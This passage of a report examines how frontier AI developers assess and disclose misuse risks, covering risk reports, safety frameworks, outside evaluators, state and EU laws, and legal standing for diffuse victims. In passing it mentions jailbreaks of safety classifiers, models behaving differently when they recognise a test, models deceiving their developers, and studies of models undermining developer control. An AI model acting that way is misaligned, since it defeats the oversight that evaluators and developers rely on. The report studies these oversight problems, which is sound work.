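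Vetting also favours organisations that a company already knows how to check. A bank with a large security department can apply more easily than a volunteer who maintains important free software, or a researcher in a country where OpenAI does little business. Credits reduce the price but do not help someone who cannot get approved. A developer also has a conflict of interest when it chooses which customers may use its most powerful tools, because some of them are potential competitors.

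Approving users doesn't remove the risk, because criminals can take over their accounts. If a programme admits 10,000 people and criminals take over one account in 1,000, they will have ten accounts with functions withheld from the public version. The Preparedness Framework suggests testing whether banned users can create new accounts, but stolen accounts are a different problem, since the original owner may have passed every check. Developers therefore need to keep monitoring trusted users, even though those users are the most likely to have good reasons for requests that look like attacks.

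Tiered access still seems better than giving everyone the strongest functions or withholding them from all defenders. Its value depends on how quickly defenders use the time it gives them. If a model with similar abilities and downloadable weights appears a year later, the restriction will have protected people only where someone found the flaws, fixed them and got the fixes installed.

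## How do developers account for their assessments, and who can check them?

Most of what outsiders know about release decisions comes from the companies that made them. A company's frontier safety framework sets out in advance which abilities will require which protections. When the company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's test results and safeguards. Some companies have also begun to publish risk reports, which cover all their models at a given date and estimate how much danger remains.

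Readers need to know the test conditions to interpret the results in a system card. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it tests for dangerous abilities at the highest reasoning setting, to see the most the models can do, but runs safety tests at the lowest setting, because most people use the models that way. An attacker has no reason to choose the lowest setting, so those safety results are a better guide to ordinary use than to deliberate misuse.

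Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months. The report has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If a model is dangerous in absolute terms, Anthropic has to say so, even when competitors' models are just as dangerous. It also has to report any important departure from the safeguards it described in its previous report.

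Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, must also approve the report.

### What Anthropic reported about chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic published its second risk report of 2026 on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. The company assesses two weapons threats separately. One is that a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a known kind of weapon. The other is that a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

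Anthropic's risk reports cover each threat in the same order: the threat model, the models concerned, what they can do and how people use them, the safeguards, and an overall rating. For known weapons, the evidence includes a section on universal jailbreaks and how the company has dealt with them.

In August, Anthropic rated both risks as low but stressed substantial uncertainty about new weapons, according to a news report on Webull. It stopped short of saying its models could replace the scarce specialists.

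The two ratings probably rest on different grounds. Anthropic's policy commits it to strong protections against help with known weapons, so a low rating for those weapons depends on the protections working. The rating for new weapons depends more on what the models still cannot do. Those limits are harder to establish because few people are qualified to judge whether a model has matched a world-leading weapons expert.

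The same part of the report contains a serious admission about the protections. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The 133 million exchanges average about 400,000 a day. If only one in ten million had given someone useful help with a weapon, there would have been 13 such cases.

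Anthropic presumably knew who its contractors were, so the gap was less dangerous than it would have been in a public product. Webull reported that the company had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. Red-teaming the classifiers would not have revealed the gap, because a red team measures how well a filter works when it is running, and finding this gap required someone to check whether the filter was running at all.

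Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had been sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. His favourable view assumes that the company is not "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the public version cannot check.

Anthropic's policy allows it to redact a risk report for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety, or personal privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. Readers can therefore tell that something is missing, but they often can't tell whether it would change the rating.

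At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy. Outside review is compulsory only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model that helped people make biological weapons would not trigger this rule by itself, however much Anthropic withheld about it. The Trust can still ask for a review of any report.

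### How much do the frameworks commit companies to?

SaferAI, the nonprofit that modelled the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, also examined whether outsiders could hold companies to their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives the relevant quotation from the framework, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so a company could point to the exact judgement it disputed.

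Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers for each criterion would have scored 51%, so most of the companies could have improved a great deal without developing new practices.

The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and the best available practices combined would have scored 75%. Most companies had no executive dedicated to risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, though banks ordinarily have both. Risk analysis was weak at every company, and even the best practices combined would have scored only 28%.

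Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified. None reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. That result partly reflects disagreement among researchers about whether to decide on releases by comparing an estimated risk with a fixed limit. But Stelling and colleagues would also have accepted a limit in words if someone could check whether the company had met it, so terms like "severe" and "acceptable" did not qualify.

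The study also found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most important actions, including pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. The study reasonably allows that some flexibility is practical when the science is so uncertain. It concludes that the frameworks are more useful for improving a company's own practice than for holding it to account.

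The scores measure companies' written policies, which may differ from their practice. A careful company with a vague policy would score lower than a careless one with a precise policy. The company with the highest score fell short of its own policy in the case of the contractors' unfiltered chats.

The scores are also out of date for at least one company. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. Under the new version, Anthropic must report more but commits to less. The policy lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it cannot commit to the second, more ambitious list alone. Stelling and colleagues had already found some commitments weakening without a clear explanation, but Anthropic explained this change by saying that competitors would carry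 on if it stopped alone. OpenAI, by contrast, was still using its April 2025 framework when it released Astra.

### Which disclosures are compulsory?

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In the EU, developers of the most capable models must comply with the AI Act, and they can choose to sign the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice as a way to show that they do.

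| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must publish | A framework, and a report with each new model | Largely the same as in California | Summaries, where these help to manage the risk |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission, since August 2026 |
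| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European approach relies less on the public to check assessments. Companies that sign the code give their full framework and a detailed report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and may publish only summaries. In California, the public can read the framework itself, although a developer can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

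California's law makes a developer's own framework enforceable, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to act "as appropriate". The $1 million fine is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

A company can also keep its best-known promises in a document that the law doesn't enforce. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. Critics may therefore find a broken promise in the policy, but the attorney general enforces the compliance documents.

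The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. California's definition mostly covers cases where someone has already been hurt, or where a model has deceived its developer in a way that increases the danger. A developer that went eleven months without a required filter would probably not have to report it if no harm followed. Airlines learn a great deal from near misses, but a regulator that heard only about AI-assisted disasters would learn about safety failures much too late.

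No federal statute has displaced these state laws, though the Senate negotiators' draft would override them if Congress passed it. The main promise of outside scrutiny at the federal level is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies voluntarily pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### Who gets to look inside?

For several years, outside testing mostly meant giving specialists a nearly finished model shortly before release. SecureBio assessed GPT-6.2 Astra this way over 18 days, and OpenAI corrected a weakness as a result. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such tests as a way to confirm safety claims and protect against blind spots.

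Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this access is too limited. Some dangers arise inside the company long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, and testers cannot tell from the model alone whether, for example, monitoring covers every use of it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. These arguments are mainly about models acting on their own, but the point about procedures also applies to misuse. Testers who had only the public version of Claude could not have discovered that the contractors' version lacked a filter.

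Some developers have experimented with giving evaluators deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let evaluators use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning.

In October, Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would receive "employee-like access". The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Under the terms described in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. The terms also allow METR to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

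OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is unusually open about the conditions. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the right to explain such limits publicly was an essential part of Apollo's agreement.

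| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed questions about models undermining their developer's control | OpenAI's alignment tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| What the developer can withhold | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

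Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule guards against misunderstandings, but it could also discourage evaluators from following up on an employee's warning that was never put in writing.

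OpenAI also has some influence over when assessors publish their findings. It receives Transluce's report before publication, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about poor management.

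Many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agreed, though he welcomed the choice of organisations and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. As one useful protection, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the executives cannot keep an embarrassing result from the committee that oversees them.

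The main limitation for catastrophic misuse is that outsiders get the deepest access when they study what a model might do by itself, and less when they study what a terrorist might do with it. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on whether its models and monitoring behave as intended during training and internal use. At Anthropic, SecureBio covers biology but has less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

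### What deeper access can reveal

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's research, a different risk from misuse. It is still the best available example of how a public account can differ from a private one.

In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports, however, that in the private version the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

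The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to a doubling. This mattered because a doubling was part of the company's own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A public rating of "low" for biological weapons could conceal a similar difference, and METR did not review that part of the report.

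For its review, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It could redact any non-public information from the review, a much broader scope than the categories it announced in October. METR could disclose that redactions had affected its conclusions, but readers still had to take those conclusions largely on trust.

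Some critics don't think METR has earned that trust. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is too small and too close to the industry. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

METR contradicted Anthropic in November, which is some evidence against this criticism. Gyges's other objection, that METR has authority at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it, is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

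### When is secrecy justified?

It would clearly help an attacker to know the wording that got past a filter, the subjects the filter fails to recognise, the steps at which a model's laboratory advice is reliable, and how a company guards its weights. Some of this becomes safer to publish once the developer has fixed the problem. If Anthropic had announced in 2025 that its filters were not running for contractors, it would have invited misuse, but by August 2026, after the repair, the same announcement gave attackers very little useful information.

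Companies also withhold information to protect their business. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report left out text that might increase misuse, as well as commercially sensitive text that the company judged would not bring enough public benefit if published. In a later Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, four of the five redactions protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. Companies argue that commercial secrecy and public safety overlap, because publishing training methods could help less careful developers catch up. That concern is fair for methods of building stronger models, but it has little bearing on how many virologists tested a model, how long they had, how often they disagreed, or what result would have led the company to withhold the model. Publishing those details would help readers judge the assessment without helping anyone make a weapon.

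Confidential review is a reasonable substitute for publishing the dangerous details. The public does not need to read the questions that defeated a filter if competent reviewers have seen them and confirmed that the filter was fixed. But sharing secrets with reviewers gives attackers another place to steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive but described both incidents as near misses.

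Confidential review works less well for the reasoning behind a decision. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that an auditor normally checks clear claims against settled standards, and that neither exists yet for the danger of losing control of AI. If the experts who see the evidence can publish only their verdicts, other researchers cannot find their mistakes or develop better standards. The same problem applies to biological misuse, which also has no settled standard for "significant" help.

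A company could also show the evidence in confidence to a public body. In November 2026, the business committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December on the grounds that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

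The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that he recognised the case for not publishing the material, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). Anthropic's stated reason applies to a confidential copy only if Anthropic expects the committee to leak it, since a document kept secret cannot accelerate a competitor.

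## Who are the victims when anyone could be harmed?

The people a mistaken assessment could harm most are usually absent when a developer makes it. When the risk is an epidemic, the developer cannot even identify them.

Diffuse harm is harm or risk that affects so many people that nobody can name or trace them. The term covers four problems, and solving one may not help with the others.

Sometimes the victims can be identified only after the harm occurs. If a terrorist uses a model to plan a nerve gas attack on a railway station, nobody can know beforehand who will die, but hospitals and police could identify the dead within days.

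In other cases the victims are easy to find, but each has lost very little. Suppose a gang uses a model to run a card fraud that takes $2 from each of 100 million people. Bank records would identify them all. The gang would have stolen $200 million, but many victims would never notice, and hardly any would hire a lawyer over $2.

Harm can also be impossible to trace to one model. An attacker might use one company's chatbot to choose a hospital, another company's to write malware, and a downloaded model to adapt the malware. The patients would know that someone had hurt them, but not which developer, if any, to hold responsible.

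Finally, some victims may not be born yet. With a model's help, an attacker might contaminate a region's groundwater for decades, or release a virus that never dies out. The developer cannot consult these future victims, and it may no longer exist when they fall ill.

An engineered epidemic could raise all four problems at once. Before release, the hardest is usually that nobody knows who the victims would be.

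### Identified and statistical victims

An identified victim is a particular person in danger, even if nobody knows the person's name. A statistical victim is someone who will probably be harmed but whom nobody can pick out yet. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, Norman Daniels contrasts a person lying injured in a wrecked car with the person who, according to traffic records, will be in a similar crash tomorrow.

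The economist Thomas Schelling made the distinction famous in a 1968 essay. He predicted that if a six-year-old girl needed thousands of dollars for an operation to keep her alive until Christmas, strangers would send more small change than the post office could handle. But he expected very little response if hospitals were going to deteriorate without a new sales tax and a few more patients would die as a result.

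In 1987, people sent more than $700,000 to the family of Jessica McClure, a toddler trapped in a Texas well. Small and Loewenstein, in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003), point out that the same money might have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care. They also tested whether people respond to a victim's personal story or just to knowing that the victim has already been determined. In their laboratory experiment, people gave more to a stranger who had lost money if a draw had already selected the stranger than if the draw was still to come. They were told nothing else about the stranger.

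Later results have been less consistent. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, records that a 2024 repeat of a well-known 2007 experiment on donations found no difference between identifiable and statistical victims. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a different experiment with 2,003 Americans and found no sign that people favour a single identified victim. Neither team repeated the draw experiment, so their results don't show whether merely settling who the victim is makes a difference.

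In the earlier example, a developer choosing whether to protect the extorted patients or the people a possible epidemic could harm would be choosing between identified and statistical victims. Even if people turn out to feel much the same about both groups, the developer still has to decide whether it owes them the same protection.

### One risk divided among eight billion people

The invented epidemic's 100 expected deaths a year, divided among 8 billion people, add only about 1.25 in 100 million to each person's yearly risk of death. That is far below the level that Britain's nuclear industry treats as broadly acceptable, so a regulator that judged each person's risk separately could approve nearly 80 such models one after another without any approval breaking the rule. If each model attracted its own attackers, the expected toll would be almost 8,000 deaths a year, with nearly an 8% chance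 of at least one such attack within ten years.

The result also depends on how many people share the risk. If the same 100 expected deaths fell on a town of 10,000, each resident would face a 1 in 100 chance of dying every year, and no regulator would allow it. The same danger would be approved if it were spread across the world, even though just as many people would be expected to die.

Each person's annual risk of death also doesn't show whether the losses are steady or come in a catastrophe. It is 1.25 in 100 million whether 100 people die separately every year or a million die together once every 10,000 years on average.

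People who judge each person's risk separately can argue that nobody bears the combined risk. Each of the world's 8 billion people might sensibly accept a tiny risk in exchange for a useful model, just as people accept much larger risks when they drive to work. If everyone would have accepted that risk, it is hard to say whom the developer has wronged.

But that agreement depends on not knowing who the victims would be. Suppose a sealed envelope already contained the names of the million people who would die if the attack took place. Opening it would turn them from statistical victims into identified ones without changing what could happen to them. It would be strange if the developer owed them more protection once someone had read the list.

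A better argument for favouring identified victims is that they often face much greater danger. One person who will certainly die without help and 100 people who each have a 1% chance of dying both represent one expected death. Many people would help the person facing certain death because fairness favours whoever is worst off. Others would treat the two cases equally because the expected number of deaths is the same. Daniels calls this a reasonable disagreement.

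A developer doesn't have to settle this question to avoid approving one model after another. Like British regulators, it can set one limit to protect any individual in unusual danger and another for the total risk, and count competitors' models towards the second. The fairness argument supports the first limit but is no reason to drop the second.

### Whose complaint will a court hear?

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against governments only from people or groups who can claim to be victims themselves, not from anyone suing on behalf of the general public. Two recent judgments show how awkward this rule becomes when a danger reaches almost everyone.

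In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), four older women and an association with more than 2,000 members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The women described how heatwaves kept them indoors and worsened their health. One had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room.

The court accepted that older women were especially vulnerable, but it rejected all four women's complaints. Each had to prove that she was highly exposed to the effects of climate change and had a pressing need for individual protection. The court set this threshold "especially high" because climate change affects everyone to some degree, and a looser test would have let practically anybody sue. It thought that reasonable precautions could relieve the conditions the four women described.

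The court accepted the association's complaint, although it had rejected those of its members. The association had to be lawfully established, have the defence of people's rights among its formal purposes, and be genuinely qualified to represent those affected. It did not have to show that any of its members would have counted as a victim. The court then found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life.

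Sefkow-Werner's *Consistent inconsistencies in the ECtHR's approach to victim status and locus standi* contrasts the high threshold for the women with the mostly formal criteria for the association. It seems odd that suitable statutes counted for more than medical certificates. But when a harm is diffuse, it makes some sense to let one organisation present the common problem, because the judges then don't have to work out which of several million people is suffering most.

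Less than ten months later, the court reached almost the opposite result in *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). For decades, criminal groups, businesses and residents had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste in an area around Naples and Caserta where about 2.9 million people live.

This time, individuals only had to show that they had lived for a considerable time in one of 90 municipalities that the Italian government had listed as affected, not that the pollution had made them ill. The authorities had known about the dumping since at least the early 1990s, and a parliamentary commission had reported rising cancer rates in 1996. The court held that uncertainty about the effect on any one person did not remove the government's duty to protect people's lives, and that Italy had failed to meet it. Heri (2025) describes this as a "risk-based approach to causality".

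But the court refused to hear the five associations that had also complained, because it had made its exception for associations only in the context of climate change. It also turned away people from unlisted municipalities. Some of them lived in places surrounded by listed municipalities, and they argued that smoke and polluted water cross boundaries. The judges said they did not have enough evidence that the pollution had reached those homes.

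In *Victim or not*, the environmental law group ClientEarth, which had made submissions in the Italian case, treats the two judgments as conflicting. Part of the conflict is explained by the fact that Italy had a map of the danger and Switzerland did not, so the judges could limit victim status in the Italian case to people in the mapped area, without extending it to the whole population.

### Would the same reasoning apply to AI?

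Nobody could use these judgments to sue an AI company in the same court, because the European Convention on Human Rights binds only governments. The Italian case is still relevant to misuse because most of the polluters were private parties acting illegally. So a government could not answer a complaint about an AI-assisted attack simply by saying that terrorists had carried it out.

Before an attack, though, it is hard to identify anyone who could bring a complaint. The right to life applies to a dangerous activity only if the risk is "real and imminent", which involves some closeness in place and time. The Italian residents had lived beside the waste for years, whereas a person who fears that someone, somewhere, will one day use a model to start an epidemic cannot show comparable closeness to the danger. The court normally examines violations only after they have happened, and an association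 would have to persuade it to extend an exception it has so far confined to climate change.

After an attack, survivors and bereaved relatives would have a much better claim to be victims. They would still have to show what their government had failed to do, but the judgments help them here. The court asks whether reasonable measures that the authorities failed to take would have had "a real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, not whether the harm would have happened anyway. On that basis it rejected Switzerland's argument that its own emissions were too small to matter.

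The same reasoning would be useful when nobody can trace an attack to one model. If five models could have helped the attacker, the existence of the other four would not excuse the developer of any one of them. But this is an analogy with the duties of governments, and a national court might still require proof, in a claim against a company, that its model made the difference.

According to the Italian judgment, the authorities also should have identified the polluted areas, investigated the effects on health, acted against the dumping, and told residents enough to judge the risk for themselves. To address AI misuse, a government could similarly find out which hospitals and water systems are least protected, test what models can do, require safeguards, and warn those at risk.

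The court's reliance on the government's list creates a perverse incentive. People left off the list lost their chance to complain, so a government that never worked out who was most exposed to an AI-assisted attack might face fewer complaints. The judges said that the authorities could not use their own failure to investigate as an excuse, but this did not help the residents of the surrounded towns.

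The Swiss judgment offers less to people not yet born. The court said that governments' legal obligations extend to people now alive. It also observed that future generations will bear more of the damage and have no part in today's decisions, and gave this as one reason to let associations bring climate cases.

### Who can speak for everyone?

A developer is free to consult people whom a court would turn away. Besides the independent experts and civil society groups that the OECD suggests, there are several possible substitutes, and each omits somebody:

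| Whom the developer consults | What it could learn | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with greater exposure or less protection | Where an attack would do the most damage | People just outside the chosen groups |
| Associations and other representatives | What their members need and fear | People who have no organisation |
| Public health and emergency bodies | How an attack would unfold and who would get help last | People abroad, and those who avoid the authorities |
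| A panel of randomly chosen citizens | How much risk people accept after hearing the evidence | Usually children, foreigners and future generations |

The first method is the closest to an ordinary human rights assessment. Although nobody knows who would catch an engineered disease, doctors know which patients have weak immune systems and which regions have few intensive care beds. An assessor could talk to those patients and to clinics in those regions without claiming that they would be the only victims. The danger is that people will start to treat this rough guide as a strict limit on who could be harmed, as they did with the list of Italian municipalities.

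Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, propose drawing on affected users, community representatives and experts to judge the severity of AI harms. Participants would rank the harms instead of giving each a precise number, which avoids false precision. But the method relies on recorded incidents, and there has not yet been an AI-assisted epidemic whose survivors could be consulted. People who have lived through comparable disasters could fill part of the gap. Survivors of the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, for example, could explain which injuries last and what help came too late.

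The court's conditions for the Swiss association are a reasonable starting point for choosing representatives. The judges also considered its membership, its non-profit character and how openly it ran itself. Applying similar conditions would make it harder for a developer to pick a friendly organisation and present the result as public consultation. But no association could meet them for 8 billion people, and the best organised groups are not necessarily those in the greatest danger.

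A developer can show dangerous technical details in confidence to public health and emergency bodies, but not to ordinary associations. These bodies can also say how soon an outbreak would exceed the supply of hospital beds. That expertise does not entitle them to accept the risk on other people's behalf, and the government they serve may want the model for its own purposes.

A citizens' panel is better suited to judging how much risk is acceptable, but it matters who sits on it. A panel drawn only from California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, would represent about 0.5% of the people an epidemic could reach. If organisers chose 100 people at random from around the world, about four would be American. A global panel would be expensive, would need many interpreters, and could not see everything the developer's own testers had seen. But it would include people whom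 companies and national legislatures have little reason to listen to.

None of these groups can consent for everyone. A legislature can bind its own citizens, but an epidemic would spread to other countries. Developers can use consultation to find risks and needs they have missed, but they should not present it as permission.

### What experts think about the public

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts who was most vulnerable to 24 kinds of AI risk and who was most responsible for dealing with them. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasoning, and can change their minds.

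The experts' median ratings for the vulnerability of users and the affected public were 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. For most risks, they rated the affected public's responsibility at only 2 or 3. They gave the highest responsibility ratings to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risk.

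This is persuasive for catastrophic misuse. A commuter can do almost nothing to stop someone from using a model to plan a chemical attack, while the developer can strengthen the model's safeguards or withhold it. But the study is also an example of consultation by proxy, because experts rated the public's vulnerability. Most of the public fell into a single category that included consumers and employees, so a developer cannot use the results to decide whether to speak first to hospital patients, people in crowded cities or another group.

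The experts estimated a 21% chance that weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are, and a 12% chance if they take practical, cost-effective precautions. Both figures are averages of personal judgements. The study counted an event as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy, so the 21% is not the chance of mass death alone.

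A $100 billion loss spread evenly over 8 billion people is $12.50 per person. A cyberattack could therefore be a catastrophe by this definition without costing anyone enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

### Harm that builds up below the threshold

Many definitions of catastrophe count only harm that happens all at once. Suppose criminals use a model in 200 attacks on hospitals, and delays in treatment kill three patients each time, for a total of 600 deaths. None of these attacks would reach California's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident, but one attack that killed 51 people could.

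Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, found related gaps in the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, which has since been replaced. The policy defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened without it. This definition could miss cases where several models each stay below the threshold but together exceed it. It could also miss cases where a model contributes indirectly, for instance by helping to disable infrastructure in several countries during a conflict. The requirement that the devastation would not have happened without the model is the kind of test that the European court declined to apply to governments.

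Kasirzadeh also objects that no one had properly justified the numbers. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many deaths deserve special precautions, and a company could argue for a higher threshold to escape stricter rules.

It makes sense to treat a single large disaster differently because it can overwhelm hospitals that could cope with the same number of patients over a year, and because it leaves no time to correct a mistake. When harm builds up slowly, a developer can notice the pattern and tighten its safeguards early, for example after ten attacks on hospitals rather than two hundred.

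The total harm from many separate attacks can be measured only if someone collects reports of them. Each hospital knows about its own attack, and each developer sees only what people do with its own model. Regulators could set a threshold for the yearly total alongside the one for a single incident, but they would need reports from many companies and countries. They would also have to estimate how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. Otherwise, a very popular model would look dangerous merely because criminals use it as often as everyone else does.

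### When nobody has a claim

Companies may have little financial reason to count such harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. US law requires these companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 incidents, filings were available from both before and after the event.

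In half of the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. The share varied with who had suffered the harm:

| Who suffered the harm | Share of incidents whose risk type was never disclosed |
|---|---|
| Individuals or organisations | 41% |
| Groups of people | 53% |
| Society | 78% |

The gap was widest for what the study calls social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information, and concentration of power. Companies had failed to disclose the relevant risk in 98% of those incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that such harm falls on the public, so it rarely gives any one person a claim against the company. Without a claim, the company may face no cost and so have nothing to report to investors.

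The pattern varies by type of misuse. Cyberattacks and weapons were among the best disclosed risks, probably because an attack can also hurt the company. Fraud fits the explanation better. Companies never disclosed the risk in 42% of fraud cases, most of which involved a user or outsider misusing an AI system, and the people deceived bore the losses.

The study covers only companies that file with the commission, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, and it relies on incidents that reached public databases, mostly through the press. It also matches incidents to filings by general type, so a vague warning about AI could count as disclosure. The true coverage is therefore probably below half. The undisclosed share of incidents fell quickly, from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for social system harms it has barely moved, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

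Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so their explanation is an inference. If it is right, better reporting rules for investors will not draw companies' attention to the $2 frauds or the hospital attacks. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities fine companies for harms that no individual can pursue, which would turn those harms into a cost for the company.

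## How could people harmed by misuse obtain a remedy?

Suppose a terrorist uses a frontier model to plan a nerve gas attack on a railway station, killing 60 people and injuring 600. The attacker dies and leaves no money, so the survivors and bereaved families sue the developer. In an American court they would normally have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it broke that duty, and that the breach caused their losses. If they won, they would still have to collect the damages from the developer.

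No court appears to have decided such a case against an AI company. The closest are lawsuits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, and she opened a second one. Families of seven victims sued in April, and 30 people who had been at the school sued in September. They accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack.

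### Harm and duty

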